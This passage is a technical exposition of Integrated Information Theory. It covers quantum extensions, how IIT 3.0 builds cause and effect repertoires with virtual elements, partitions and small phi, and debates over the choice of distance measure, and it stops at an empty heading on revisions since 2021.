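The gate turns |+⟩ into a Bell state, in which the two qubits are entangled, meaning that their joint state is not a product of separate states or a mixture of such products. If we measure whether each qubit is 0 or 1, each result is equally likely and the two always agree, as X and Y do. The gate is deterministic, yet the condition fails, so determinism no longer guarantees it. Adding a coin doesn't restore the condition either, because Bell's theorem shows that no shared values settled in advance, without any influence between the qubits, could account for the results of every measurement on such a pair.

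Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018), in *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, dropped conditional independence to accommodate entanglement. To find a mechanism's effect, they put everything outside the mechanism into a completely mixed state, let the system evolve for one step, and keep the joint state of the purview, including its correlations. Their cuts sever connections in both directions. They want to use integration to study quantum computation and phases of matter, and they stress that they are not trying to explain consciousness and that theirs is not the only possible quantum version. Tull and Kleiner obtain the theory by applying their general recipe to quantum processes, without any copying.

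One example from Zanardi and colleagues is a pair of qubits in a Bell state that does not change. The pair has a φ of 3/4, and the single qubits have a φ of zero. They also report a Φ of 3/4, which is hard to reconcile with their definition, because a cut changes only the system's evolution, and an evolution that leaves the state unchanged still does so after a cut.

Ordinary bits raise a more serious difficulty. Call the CNOT gate's inputs A and B and its outputs C and D. C copies A, and D is on if exactly one of A and B is on. Suppose B is off and we want to know its effect alone. If A is noise, C and D both equal A, so this shared noise makes them 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each. B alone gives no information about C or D individually, but Zanardi's definitions assign it a φ of 1/2 for its effect on the pair. IIT 3.0 avoids this by sending independent noise to C and to D, which makes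 the effect repertoire a product over elements.

Albantakis, Prentner and Durham wanted a quantum theory that agrees with the classical one wherever both apply. Their solution keeps a version of the condition but applies it to blocks of entangled qubits:

1. Let the system evolve with the mechanism in its current state and everything else completely mixed, as Zanardi and colleagues do.
2. Divide the purview into as many blocks as possible such that the result is a mixture of states in which no block is entangled with another.
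3. Take the state of each block separately and multiply.

In the example with B, the result is a mixture of |00⟩ and |11⟩. Neither is entangled, so C and D are separate blocks. Multiplying their states removes the correlation, and B has no effect, as in the classical analysis. A Bell state, by contrast, forms a single block and passes through unchanged. When the gate produces one, the pair of inputs has a φ of 2 and neither input has any by itself. (These values use a measure from version 4.0, so they are not comparable with Zanardi's.)

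This is the better extension of IIT because it separates entanglement from correlations caused by noise, but it is incomplete. A known test identifies entanglement in any state of two qubits, but it can miss some forms in larger mixed states, and finding the blocks remains a research problem. The calculation of causes works only for reversible evolution. A measurement destroys information about the earlier state, and the paper gives no way to assign probabilities to the infinitely many states that might have preceded it. The proposal also goes only as far as φ, so it cannot yet identify a complex. Finally, the classical condition holds or fails for a whole system, but the blocks must be worked out again for each mechanism, state and purview, so two qubits may count as separate units in one calculation and as a single unit in another.

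## Cause and effect repertoires

IIT 3.0 builds repertoires one element at a time, which is possible because each element has its own update rule. The effect repertoire is a product over the elements of the purview, and the cause repertoire is a product over the elements of the mechanism. Both products assume more independence than the system has, which causes most of the difficulties with repertoires.

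### The effect repertoire

Mayner and colleagues describe the effect repertoire in terms of what an experimenter would do to the candidate system:

1. Fix the elements of the mechanism in their current state.
2. Noise all the other elements.
3. For each element of the purview, find the probability of each of its possible next states.
4. Multiply these probabilities to get a distribution over the purview's joint states.

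If m is the mechanism's current state and p = (p1, ..., pk) is a possible next state of the purview, then

effect repertoire (p) = Pr(p1 | m) × Pr(p2 | m) × ... × Pr(pk | m)

where each factor is an average over all the states of the noised elements.

In the network ABC, for example, the mechanism A is on and the purview is the whole network. B and C are noise, so their four joint states are equally likely.

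| Purview element | Its rule when A is on | Chance of being on next, given A on | Chance with no mechanism fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | copies C | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | opposite of B | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If A is on now, multiplying the elements' chances gives a probability of 3/16 for each of the four next states in which A is on and 1/16 for each of the four in which it is off.

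The last column of the table gives the *unconstrained* effect repertoire, which results from noising every element. *Effect information* is the distance (EMD) between the effect repertoire and its unconstrained counterpart. For product distributions like these, the EMD is the sum of the changes in each element's probability. Only B's probability changes, from 1/4 to 1/2, so the effect information of A is 1/4.

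The unconstrained effect repertoire is not uniform, because random inputs turn an OR gate on three times in four and an AND gate on one time in four. Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, summarise it as uniform, but Oizumi and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't. In this example, a uniform baseline would also give 1/4, but the difference would come from A's next state, which A does not influence. It would also attribute effects to elements that have none. If a fourth element received a signal from ABC and sent nothing back, fixing its state would leave the chances that A, B and C turn on at 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which differ from a uniform distribution by 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

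### Virtual elements

Multiplying the elements' separate probabilities ignores any correlation between them. For example, the next states of A and B are correlated because both depend on C. The table shows the probabilities of their joint next states with and without this correlation, without fixing the state of any mechanism.

| A and B at the next step | A and B share C's noise | Each gets its own noise from C |
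|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

IIT 3.0 uses separate noise, which Oizumi and colleagues implement by replacing each noised element with *virtual elements*, one for each of its targets, that take random states independently of one another. In ABC, every element feeds the other two, so noising the whole network takes six virtual elements. If A is fixed, only B and C need replacing, which takes four. PyPhi doesn't need to create virtual elements, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the same result.

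This is a stronger assumption than conditional independence, which applies only given the current state of the *whole* system. Here the state of C is unknown, and IIT 3.0 removes the resulting correlation by calculating as if the network were wired differently.

The reason, according to Mayner and colleagues, is that correlations arising outside the mechanism and purview should not count as constraints due to the mechanism. In the table above, there is no mechanism, but the distribution with shared noise is still not a product. IIT measures integration by comparing repertoires with products, and the distance between the two columns is 1/8, so a mechanism with no elements would appear to bind A and B together. Virtual elements also make the calculation more efficient, according to *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, which describes the version with shared noise as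 the natural definition.

One drawback is that impossible states get positive probabilities. If A is on now, the network can only go to 001, 100, 111 or 110, but the repertoire we calculated assigns a total probability of 3/8 to the other four states.

A more serious problem is that some real effects disappear, because a mechanism can change the relation between two elements' next states without changing the probabilities of either element's states. Mechanism A does this to the pair AC.

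| A and C at the next step | Shared noise, A on now | Shared noise, A off now | IIT 3.0, A on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

If an experimenter switched A on and off while B and C varied at random, the joint distribution over this purview would change. Yet in IIT 3.0, A has no effect on the purview. One defense is that the change also depends on B, and that the theory attributes it to the mechanism AB. For example, C is certain to turn on when A is on and B is off. This is a reasonable way to attribute the effect, but it means that a mechanism's effect repertoire omits some of what an experiment on that mechanism would reveal.

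### The cause repertoire

The cause repertoire covers the purview's previous states. For a mechanism with one element, IIT 3.0 applies Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, as it does for a whole system, except that it noises the elements outside the purview and requires only the mechanism to end up in its current state, m1. (Critics dispute the uniform prior, but the definition depends on it.) Since every previous state has the same prior probability, the prior cancels out:

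cause repertoire (p) = Pr(m1 | p) / (sum of Pr(m1 | p′) over all purview states p′)

A turns on after six of the network's eight states, all except 000 and 100. When the purview is the whole network, A's cause repertoire therefore assigns each of those six states a probability of 1/6.

With no mechanism, each of the eight previous states has probability 1/8. The unconstrained *cause* repertoire is always uniform because it describes states that the experimenter sets, before any gate has acted on them. *Cause information* is the distance between the cause repertoire and this baseline. In the baseline, B and C are both off with probability 1/4, and all of that probability has to move. A third of it moves to states with B on and C off, and a third to states with C on and B off, each requiring one change of state. The last third moves to states with both on, which requires two changes. The cause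 information is therefore (1/12 × 1) + (1/12 × 1) + (1/12 × 2) = 1/3.

Cause information is higher when a state rules out more possibilities. Oizumi and colleagues use a three-input AND gate as an example. If the gate is on, all three inputs must have been on, and the cause information is 3/2. If the gate is off, only one of the eight input states is ruled out, and the cause information is 3/14, or about 0.21. When noise replaces the connections, PyPhi gives each of the eight input states a probability of 1/8 and returns a cause information of zero.

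For a mechanism with several elements, IIT 3.0 multiplies the elements' cause repertoires and divides by a constant K so that the result sums to one:

cause repertoire of M (p) = (1/K) × (product of the cause repertoires of M's elements at p)

One example is the mechanism BC, with both elements off, and the purview AB. C is outside the purview, so its previous state is treated as noise. B is an AND gate with inputs from A and C, so it is certain to be off if A was off and has a 1/2 chance of being off if A was on. C is an XOR gate with inputs from A and B, so it is off only if A and B were in the same state.

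| Previous state of AB | Repertoire of B (off) | Repertoire of C (off) | Product | After dividing by K = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

In *Computing Integrated Information*, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) rewrite IIT 3.0 in terms of ordinary joint distributions. They propose that division by K is necessary only if the probabilities of the mechanism's elements, with all previous states equally likely, do not multiply to give their joint probability. The example contradicts this rule. B is off with probability 3/4, C is off with probability 1/2, and both are off with probability 3/8, which is the product. The rule therefore implies that no division is needed, but the products in the table sum to 1/4 instead of 1. Division is necessary because each element's repertoire includes the uniform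 prior over AB, so multiplying two repertoires includes the prior twice.

### Where the product differs from Bayes' rule

The ordinary Bayesian answer for BC is also 2/3 and 1/3, because B is the only element of the mechanism that receives noise. The two methods can give different answers when two elements of the mechanism share a noised input.

Suppose X and Y are both AND gates with the same two inputs, P and Z. Both gates are off, and the purview is P alone. If P was off, both gates are certain to be off. If P was on, both are off only if Z was off, which has a probability of 1/2. The odds that P was off are therefore 1 to 1/2, which is a probability of 2/3. IIT 3.0 instead gives X and Y each their own virtual Z. If P was on, the probability that both are off is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The odds that P was off become 1 to 1/4, which raises the probability to 4/5.

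Y is a duplicate of X, so observing Y after X adds no new evidence about P, but IIT 3.0 treats it as independent evidence. With ten such gates, ordinary conditioning still gives 2/3, while the product rule gives 1024/1025. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes, and it is known to give overconfident probabilities when the evidence is redundant.

Virtual elements were justified on the effect side as a way to avoid crediting a mechanism with correlations it did not produce. Here they give the mechanism more credit, because the distance from the uniform distribution is 3/10 with separate noise and only 1/6 with shared noise. They also make the duplicates appear irreducible. X alone gives P a 2/3 probability of having been off, so disconnecting Y lowers the probability from 4/5 to 2/3, and IIT counts the difference of 2/15 as integration. With shared noise, disconnecting Y would change nothing.

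The error can also go the other way, as it does in ABC when the mechanism is AB in its current state, 10, and the purview is A. Four states of the network lead to A on and B off: 010, 110, 001 and 011. A was off in three of them, so an experimenter who tried every state would find that A had been off with probability 3/4. The product rule gives 2/3, because A's current state provides no information about its previous state, and B being off makes A twice as likely to have been off as on. The product rule does not account for C's tendency to turn A and B on together. If C had been on, A could have turned on without B only if A had been off.

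If the purview is the whole network, no input is replaced with noise, and conditional independence makes the product rule exact. The repertoire of AB over ABC gives 1/4 to each of the four states. A is off in three of them, so the total probability that A is off is 3/4. The repertoires over A alone and over ABC therefore give different probabilities for A. This can't happen with effect repertoires, because each element of the purview contributes the same factor whatever else the purview includes.

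### States with no possible past

The product can also be zero for every previous state, as it is for 010, which ABC cannot enter by itself. For A to be off, B and C must both have been off, but for B to be on, A and C must both have been on. Every previous state therefore gets a zero from at least one of these gates, so K is zero and we cannot divide by it. In Krohn and Ostwald's table of backward probabilities for this network, the entries for 010 and 011 are undefined.

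PyPhi's documentation lists an error for such states on its *exceptions* page. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* instead uses a uniform distribution with an intensity of zero. This makes φ zero because the theory multiplies distances from a repertoire by that repertoire's intensity. Tull and Kleiner set φ to zero directly.

A convention for zero repertoires does not cover every impossible state, though. For example, the mechanism AB cannot be in state 01 in ABC. If the purview is C, the product is zero, because A's being off requires C to have been off and B's being on requires C to have been on. But if the purview is A, C is treated as noise, and virtual elements allow C to have been off for A and on for B. The result is an ordinary repertoire in which A was on with probability 1, even though the mechanism's state cannot occur. Checking the state of the whole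 candidate system first, as PyPhi does, avoids this problem.

### Extending a repertoire to the whole system

Repertoires over different purviews have different numbers of states, so IIT needs a common format to compare them. The *extended* repertoire supplies the missing elements from the unconstrained repertoire:

extended repertoire = (repertoire over the purview) × (unconstrained repertoire over the other elements)

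For BC over AB, C is the only missing element, and its unconstrained cause repertoire is 1/2 on and 1/2 off. The 2/3 for AB = 00 therefore becomes 1/3 each for 000 and 001, and the 1/3 for AB = 11 becomes 1/6 each for 110 and 111.

The extension adds no information about C, even where the mechanism could provide some. If we calculate the repertoire of BC over ABC directly, state 111 has a probability of zero, because A and C together would have turned B on, but in the extended repertoire its probability is still 1/6. For effect repertoires, the choice of purview sometimes makes no difference. For example, the extended effect repertoire of A over B is the same as its effect repertoire over ABC, because A changes only B's probabilities.

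Krohn and Ostwald use the term "maximum entropy distribution" for the unconstrained repertoire in both directions, and PyPhi uses similar language. In the effect direction, the term fits the random inputs but not the resulting distribution, since a gate that is on three times in four has less than maximum entropy.

The extended repertoires of a candidate system all fit into one space. Oizumi and colleagues give this space one axis for each possible past state and one for each possible future state, so the space for ABC has 16 axes. Each concept is a point in the space, and the distances between points can be used to compare whole conceptual structures.

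### Cause-effect information

IIT 3.0 defines a mechanism's *cause-effect information* as the smaller of its cause information and its effect information. For A over ABC, it is the minimum of 1/3 and 1/4, which is 1/4.

Oizumi and colleagues justify taking the minimum with two extreme cases. If an element receives signals from the system but sends none back, an outside observer could learn about the system's past from the element's state, but nothing in the system can respond to it. If an element sends signals but receives none, it affects the system's future, but nothing the system did can have influenced it. From the system's own perspective, neither element should count, and the minimum is zero in both cases. They compare a mechanism to a bottleneck, whose information about the past exists for the system only to the extent that it also makes a difference to the future, and vice versa.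 Current versions of the theory still require both a cause and an effect, and *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) defines "physical" as taking and making a difference.

The extreme cases show that the measure should be zero when either side is zero. The minimum meets this condition, but so does the product of the two numbers. Oizumi and colleagues accept that other measures may fit the cases, but say the minimum best captures the idea of a bottleneck.

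Because cause-effect information is the minimum of cause information and effect information, increasing the larger of the two doesn't change it. If A were off instead of on, we could tell that both its inputs, B and C, had been off, and A's cause information would be 1 instead of 1/3. Its effect information would still be 1/4, because B's chance of being on would fall from 1/4 to zero. A's cause-effect information is therefore 1/4 whether A is on or off.

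### Does the cause repertoire describe causes?

Applying Bayes' rule to a system's current state gives an inference about its past, much as a doctor infers the likely origin of a symptom. But a state, like a symptom, can be good evidence of something that did not cause it, so calling the result a cause repertoire needs justification.

Krohn and Ostwald's version of the theory derives both repertoires from a single joint distribution, without reference to causes. They multiply a uniform distribution over previous states by the transition probabilities. For ABC, this gives a table of 64 pairs of previous and current states, in which the eight pairs that can occur each have probability 1/8. Conditioning on the earlier state gives effect repertoires, and conditioning on the later one gives cause repertoires. The results for state 100 match the φ values of the six concepts in the 2014 paper.

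Krohn and Ostwald want to estimate the joint distribution from recordings of brain activity. They conclude that IIT needs neither interventions nor virtual elements, but both conclusions go too far. Virtual elements drop out only because Krohn and Ostwald factorise the distribution instead. The joint table alone gives a probability of 1/4 that A and B are both on, and getting IIT 3.0's value of 3/16 takes an extra multiplication. They are right that the two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but both procedures assume independence.

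The uniform distribution over previous states still involves interventions. A recording of ABC alternating between 100 and 001 would contain only two of the eight pairs, and A changes state in both. Applying Bayes' rule to the recorded frequencies would imply that A's previous state determines its current one, although A has no connection to itself. Krohn and Ostwald grant that interventions have the advantage of defining probabilities for states that nobody could otherwise observe.

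This example is also the best argument for calling the repertoire causal. When an experimenter sets the earlier elements independently of one another, an earlier element can be correlated with A's current state only if it influences A. This holds even if the settings are not equally likely. In the cause repertoire of A, the previous state of A is on or off with equal probability, as it should be. The inference still goes from the current state to earlier ones, but unlike the doctor's, it uses the results of a randomised experiment.

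The experiment, however, reveals the range of *potential* causes, and "potential" is Oizumi and colleagues' own word. ABC may have reached 100 from 110 or from 001, and the cause repertoire of A is the same in both cases. Albantakis, Marshall, Hoel and Tononi developed a separate theory of actual causes in *What caused what?* (2017). One of its theorems covers gates, including OR and AND gates, that turn on when every input in at least one of several sets is on. The actual cause of such a gate being on must consist of inputs that were on. For A, the actual cause is therefore B if the network came from 110 and C if it came from 001. This is what "the cause" would usually mean in ordinary English. In IIT 3.0, Oizumi and colleagues use "one cause" to mean a probability distribution over the past states of one set of inputs.

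### What "information" means

Information in IIT is supposed to be causal and intrinsic to the system. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, information depends on the statistical relation between a source and a destination. Tononi and his collaborators call that notion extrinsic because it describes the relation as an outside observer would. Lombardi and López point out that Shannon's mathematics does not settle what information is, and they ask which of the usual interpretations would suit IIT.

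They consider three accounts of information. On the first, information is whatever provides knowledge, so it depends on what somebody can learn, but IIT is meant to describe consciousness as an objective phenomenon. On the second, information is a physical signal or a property of one, so it needs a carrier, but IIT places no conditions on how elements influence one another. On the third, information is purely formal, so accidental correlations count, and these could hardly explain anything about consciousness.

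Lombardi and López propose that information requires a causal link, which can be tested by manipulation. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution. For example, if two television sets receive the same broadcast, each set's picture is excellent evidence of the other's, but switching off one set does not affect the other, so no information passes between them. Switching off the transmitter affects both. Lombardi and López argue that IIT already works this way, because it calculates repertoires by perturbing the system into all its states. They don't consider it a problem that the perturbation comes from outside, since it reveals a causal link that exists inside the system.

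Lombardi and López disagree with one statement by Tononi and his collaborators, that IIT 3.0 treats integrated information and causation as identical. If they were identical, one of the two terms would be redundant, and the theory could just as well be called integrated causation theory. Other philosophers, Matthew Baxendale and Garrett Mindt, have argued that equating the two makes IIT's account circular. Lombardi and López propose explaining information in terms of causation, and causation in terms of manipulation, which would avoid the circularity.

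This interpretation fits the single-element cause repertoire well, because every number in it is a frequency that an experimenter could in principle measure by setting the system's states. It fits less well when IIT 3.0 multiplies repertoires together. An experimenter who set P and Z at random and kept the trials in which both AND gates were off would find that P had been off in 2/3 of them. No manipulation of that system would produce the 4/5 that IIT 3.0 gives, which is the correct figure for a different system, where each gate has its own Z. On the effect side, A is a cause of the joint state of A and C by Woodward's test, since switching A changes the distribution of that joint state, but the effect repertoire shows no change.

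Lombardi and López do not discuss virtual elements, so their defence covers the transition table and the use of Bayes' rule, but not the product rules. Tull and Kleiner identify the same gap in mathematical terms. Their general framework places almost no conditions on what can serve as a cause or effect repertoire, and they suggest adding axioms that would guarantee a causal interpretation and, ideally, allow only one definition. An axiom requiring repertoires to match the results of experiments on the actual system would rule out the definitions in IIT 3.0.

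## Splitting a mechanism: small phi and the choice of distance

A group of elements may do nothing together that its members don't do separately. IIT 3.0 tests for this by splitting the group, along with its purview, and checking whether the repertoire changes. Oizumi and colleagues give the example of two gates that share their inputs. One turns on when an even number of inputs is on, and the other when a majority is on. If both gates are on, every input must have been on, which neither gate's state implies by itself. But unless something responds to the combination, such as an AND gate that receives signals from both, the pair has no causal role of its own and does not exist as a unit from the system's perspective.

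### Partitions and the earth mover's distance

A partition divides the mechanism M into M1 and M2 and the purview P into P1 and P2. M1 keeps its connections with P1, M2 keeps its connections with P2, and noise replaces every connection that crosses between the parts. Since the parts are then independent, Mayner and colleagues calculate the partitioned repertoire as a product:

partitioned repertoire (p1, p2) = repertoire of M1 over P1 (p1) × repertoire of M2 over P2 (p2)

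Any of these four pieces can be empty, as long as each part contains at least one element. If M1 is empty, the first factor is the unconstrained repertoire of P1. If P1 is empty, M1 has nothing to constrain and the factor is 1. If the mechanism and the purview have k elements between them (an element that belongs to both counts twice), there are 2^(k−1) − 1 partitions.

IIT 3.0 compares the whole repertoire with the partitioned one by the EMD. Let f(x, y) be the amount of probability that moves from state x to state y. The EMD between distributions p and q is

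D(p, q) = minimum of the sum of f(x, y) × d(x, y) over all pairs of states

where p(x) is the total that starts at x, q(y) is the total that ends at y, and d(x, y) is the *ground distance* between the two states. For binary elements, this is the number that differ, known as the Hamming distance. Oizumi and colleagues argue that, from the system's own perspective, a change in two elements should count for more than a change in one.

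In these terms, small phi is

φ(M, P) = minimum over partitions of D(whole repertoire, partitioned repertoire)

The partition that gives this minimum is the minimum information partition (MIP).

We can work this out for the mechanism BC, with both elements off, and the purview AB in the past. The cause repertoire gives AB = 00 a probability of 2/3 and AB = 11 a probability of 1/3. The mechanism and the purview have two elements each, so there are seven partitions. In the table, C / AB means the mechanism C over the purview AB, and ∅ stands for an empty piece.

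| Partition | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Distance from the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C / AB and B / ∅ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B / AB and C / ∅ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| BC / A and ∅ / B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| B / A and C / B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| BC / B and ∅ / A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B / B and C / A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| BC / ∅ and ∅ / AB | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

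The split that changes the repertoire least disconnects B from the purview. From C alone, we know only that A and B were in the same state, so 00 and 11 are equally likely. Turning the whole repertoire into this one requires moving 1/6 of the probability from 00 to 11. Those states differ in both elements, so the distance is 1/6 × 2 = 1/3.

The other six splits either disconnect C or separate A from B. The previous states of A and B then differ half the time, whereas in the whole repertoire they never differ. Half of the probability has to move to states that differ by one element, so the distance is 1/2. The minimum distance is therefore φ = 1/3.

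The effect side works the same way. The mechanism ABC in state 100 leads with certainty to 001, and there are 31 ways to split it from the purview ABC. Mayner and colleagues find that the MIP separates the next state of B from everything else. With random inputs, B turns on one time in four, so 1/4 of the probability moves from 001 to 011 and φ = 1/4.

### Core causes, core effects and concepts

A mechanism has a φ for every purview, but IIT 3.0 assigns it only one cause and one effect. The *core cause* is the cause repertoire over the past purview with the highest φ, and the *core effect* is the effect repertoire over the future purview with the highest φ. If several purviews tie for the highest φ, a further rule is needed to choose between them.

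The mechanism BC has seven possible past purviews, and five of them have a φ of zero. If the purview is A alone, for example, disconnecting C changes nothing. The purview ABC has a φ of 1/6, because separating C's previous state from the rest moves only 1/6 of the probability by one element. AB therefore has the highest φ, at 1/3. On the effect side, the mechanism ABC has a higher φ over the purview AC (1/2) than over ABC (1/4). The value for ABC is lower because the split that makes the least difference occurs at B, which AC leaves out.

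Oizumi and colleagues argue that a mechanism has only one cause. Their example is a neuron with a few strong synapses and many weak ones. The cause of its firing could be the strong synapses, the strong synapses plus some weak ones, or all the synapses plus stray receptors and cosmic rays. To justify a single cause, they appeal to a causal version of Occam's razor, on which causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity. This principle doesn't determine which cause to choose, so they add that something exists more the more difference it makes, and conclude that the cause must be the one whose loss under a partition would make the most difference.

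A mechanism forms a *concept* if its core cause and core effect both have a φ above zero. The concept's φ is the smaller of the two, as with cause-effect information. These are the results for all seven mechanisms of ABC in state 100.

| Mechanism | Highest φ for a cause | Highest φ for an effect | φ of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
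| AB | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| AC | 1/3 | 0 | none |
| BC | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| ABC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every candidate mechanism except AC produces a concept, giving six in total. AC has an irreducible cause but no irreducible effect. The only target A and C share is the AND gate B. Since C is off, B will be off at the next step whatever A does. A's other target, C, is equally likely to turn on or off while B is noise. Disconnecting A therefore changes none of the next states. If C were on, B's next state would depend on A, and AC would have an irreducible effect.

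All six concepts can coexist even though their mechanisms overlap, because exclusion does not apply between different mechanisms within a system.

### Other distances, other causes

The choice of distance affects more than the scale of these numbers. Suppose we keep the repertoires and partitions for BC and replace only the EMD. One alternative is the L1 distance, which sums the absolute changes in probability. Earlier versions of IIT used another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × log2(p/q) over all states.

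| Measure | φ of BC over AB | φ of BC over ABC | Core cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 1/3 | 1/6 | AB |
| L1 distance | 1/3 | 1/3 | tie |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.08 | 0.33 | ABC |

What counts as the cause of BC's state depends on the measure. Under the EMD, the split of AB counts double because A and B both have to change state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends only on the ratio between old and new probabilities, not on how much the states differ. Over ABC, the split with the smallest distance halves the probability of one state, which changes that ratio a lot. According to IIT, a concept's core cause is part of what an experience is like, so the choice of measure would change the content of the experience as well as its amount.

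This leads to an objection by Barrett and Mediano (2019) in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*. They argue that if Φ is a fundamental physical quantity, as IIT implies, no alternative formula should be consistent with the axioms, but there are alternatives at two levels. First, the EMD needs a distance between states, and there is no canonical one for elements with more than two states. Suppose one element's value changes by 3 and another's by 4. The distance between the two system states is 7 if we add the changes, 5 if we use the straight-line distance, and 4 if we count only the largest change. Second, the EMD is only one of many distances between probability distributions.

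The first difficulty also affects binary elements, although Barrett and Mediano don't pursue it for that case. If any two different states counted as one unit apart, both purviews in the table would have an EMD of 1/6, and BC would no longer have a unique core cause. Oizumi and colleagues' reason for counting the elements that differ justifies giving two changes more weight than one, but it doesn't justify giving them exactly twice as much.

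*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) combines seven ways of comparing distributions with five ways of approximating a system by independent parts and twelve choices of which distributions to compare, which gives 420 possible measures. Only a handful meet Tegmark's minimum requirements. One requirement is that a measure be practical to compute, which the EMD fails and the Kullback–Leibler divergence passes. Being practical to compute is a good reason to prefer a measure for laboratory data, but it gives little reason to think that the measure describes what a system is for itself, since a system doesn't have to compute its own φ.

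Tegmark also points out that using noise can overestimate integration, because some other way of making the parts independent may come closer to the original. For example, when IIT separates A from B in the repertoire of BC, the result is at a distance of 1/2 from the original. A and B are also independent in a distribution where A was certainly off and B was on with probability 1/3, and its distance from the original is only 1/3. Tegmark proposes searching for the best independent approximation instead of using the one that noise produces. Noise has the advantage, though, of corresponding to a definite intervention.

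### A metric based on similar experiences

In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, Kleiner and Tull respond to Barrett and Mediano. They accept that changing the metric changes both the quantity and the quality of experience that the algorithm assigns, and they regard the choice of metric as more a philosophical problem than a technical one. In their framework, IIT maps each physical system to a point in a space of experiences, and the distance between two points represents how similar the experiences are, so the metric should match similarity as the subject experiences it. They think this is feasible for colours, where people can judge which shades resemble one another.

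This would give researchers evidence about the metric. But they would need to know which causal structure goes with which colour, and IIT uses a metric to work out those structures. They could try several metrics and keep the one that best reproduces people's judgments, but the metric would then be an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the axioms.

The proposal also fits φ less well than it fits whole experiences. φ is the distance between a mechanism's repertoire and the repertoire it would have with certain connections cut. Kleiner and Tull treat repertoires as components of experience, but nobody has compared one component of an experience with its partitioned counterpart. Judgments about colours might constrain the distance between two complete conceptual structures. IIT 3.0 builds that distance from the same EMD as φ, so the judgments would constrain φ only indirectly.

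### The intrinsic difference

IIT's developers came to accept that the theory needs a unique measure. *Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) states that consciousness is what it is and cannot vary with the measure someone chooses. The paper explains that IIT adopted the EMD as a first attempt to capture relations between concepts. Two concepts that overlap in their purviews and states are close together in EMD, and this closeness enters into the calculation of Φ. IIT 4.0 treats such relations as separate parts of the structure, so it no longer needs the EMD to capture them.

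Its replacement is the *intrinsic difference*:

ID(p, q) = maximum over states of p × log(p/q)

where p is a state's probability in the whole repertoire and q its probability after the partition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up the same terms over all states, while the intrinsic difference keeps only the largest. The factor p is the *selectivity*, which is high if the mechanism concentrates probability on one state. The logarithm is the *informativeness*, which measures how far the partition changes that state's probability.

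Barbosa and colleagues derive the formula from three properties:

1. *Causality*: the measure is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical.
2. *Intrinsicality*: adding a purview element that the mechanism fully determines increases the measure additively (expansion). Adding a completely random element with n states divides the measure by n (dilution).
3. *Specificity*: the measure depends on a single state, the one where the difference is greatest.

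Barbosa and colleagues prove that only the intrinsic difference satisfies all three, up to a constant factor. The EMD fails on dilution because adding a purview element that the mechanism does not affect leaves it unchanged. In one of their examples, a mechanism fully determines an element B, and the intrinsic difference is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Adding a second element that the mechanism strongly constrains raises the value to 1.11. If the second element is nearly random instead, the value falls to 0.43. They hold that an outside observer could ignore the noisy element, but the mechanism must take its purview as it is.

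If we apply the intrinsic difference to BC with base-2 logarithms, φ is 0.28 over AB and 0.14 over ABC, so the core cause is AB, as it was with the EMD. The two measures agree in this example, but Barbosa and colleagues present a case in which the choice of measure changes which purview has the highest φ.

The uniqueness proof is only as strong as the three properties it assumes. Barbosa and colleagues call specificity uncontroversial but admit that the dilution factor of 1/n might look "somewhat arbitrary". They argue that a completely random element spreads each state's probability evenly over n states, so a measure tied to one state must shrink by a factor of n. This makes dilution depend on specificity, and therefore on the assumption that a mechanism selects a single state. IIT 3.0 did not make that assumption, because its core cause was a whole distribution.

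Barbosa and colleagues also changed the rules for partitions. IIT 3.0 allows a split that leaves the mechanism intact and removes an element from the purview, as with ABC over ABC. They object that this doesn't take the mechanism apart. The problem is clearest for a mechanism with one element, whose φ under the old rule depends only on the part of the purview that it constrains least. Under their rule, a partition must either divide the mechanism into at least two parts or disconnect it from the entire purview. They also allow more than two parts, which matters when two elements have opposite effects on the same target that cancel out.

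The new rule would change the results for ABC even if we kept the EMD. The φ of ABC over its own next state would rise from 1/4 to 1/2, because every remaining split disrupts A or C. For the single element A, the φ of the cause over BC would rise from 1/6 to 1/3. So the choice of partitions can matter as much as the choice of distance, but the uniqueness theorem covers only the distance.

### Revisions since 2021

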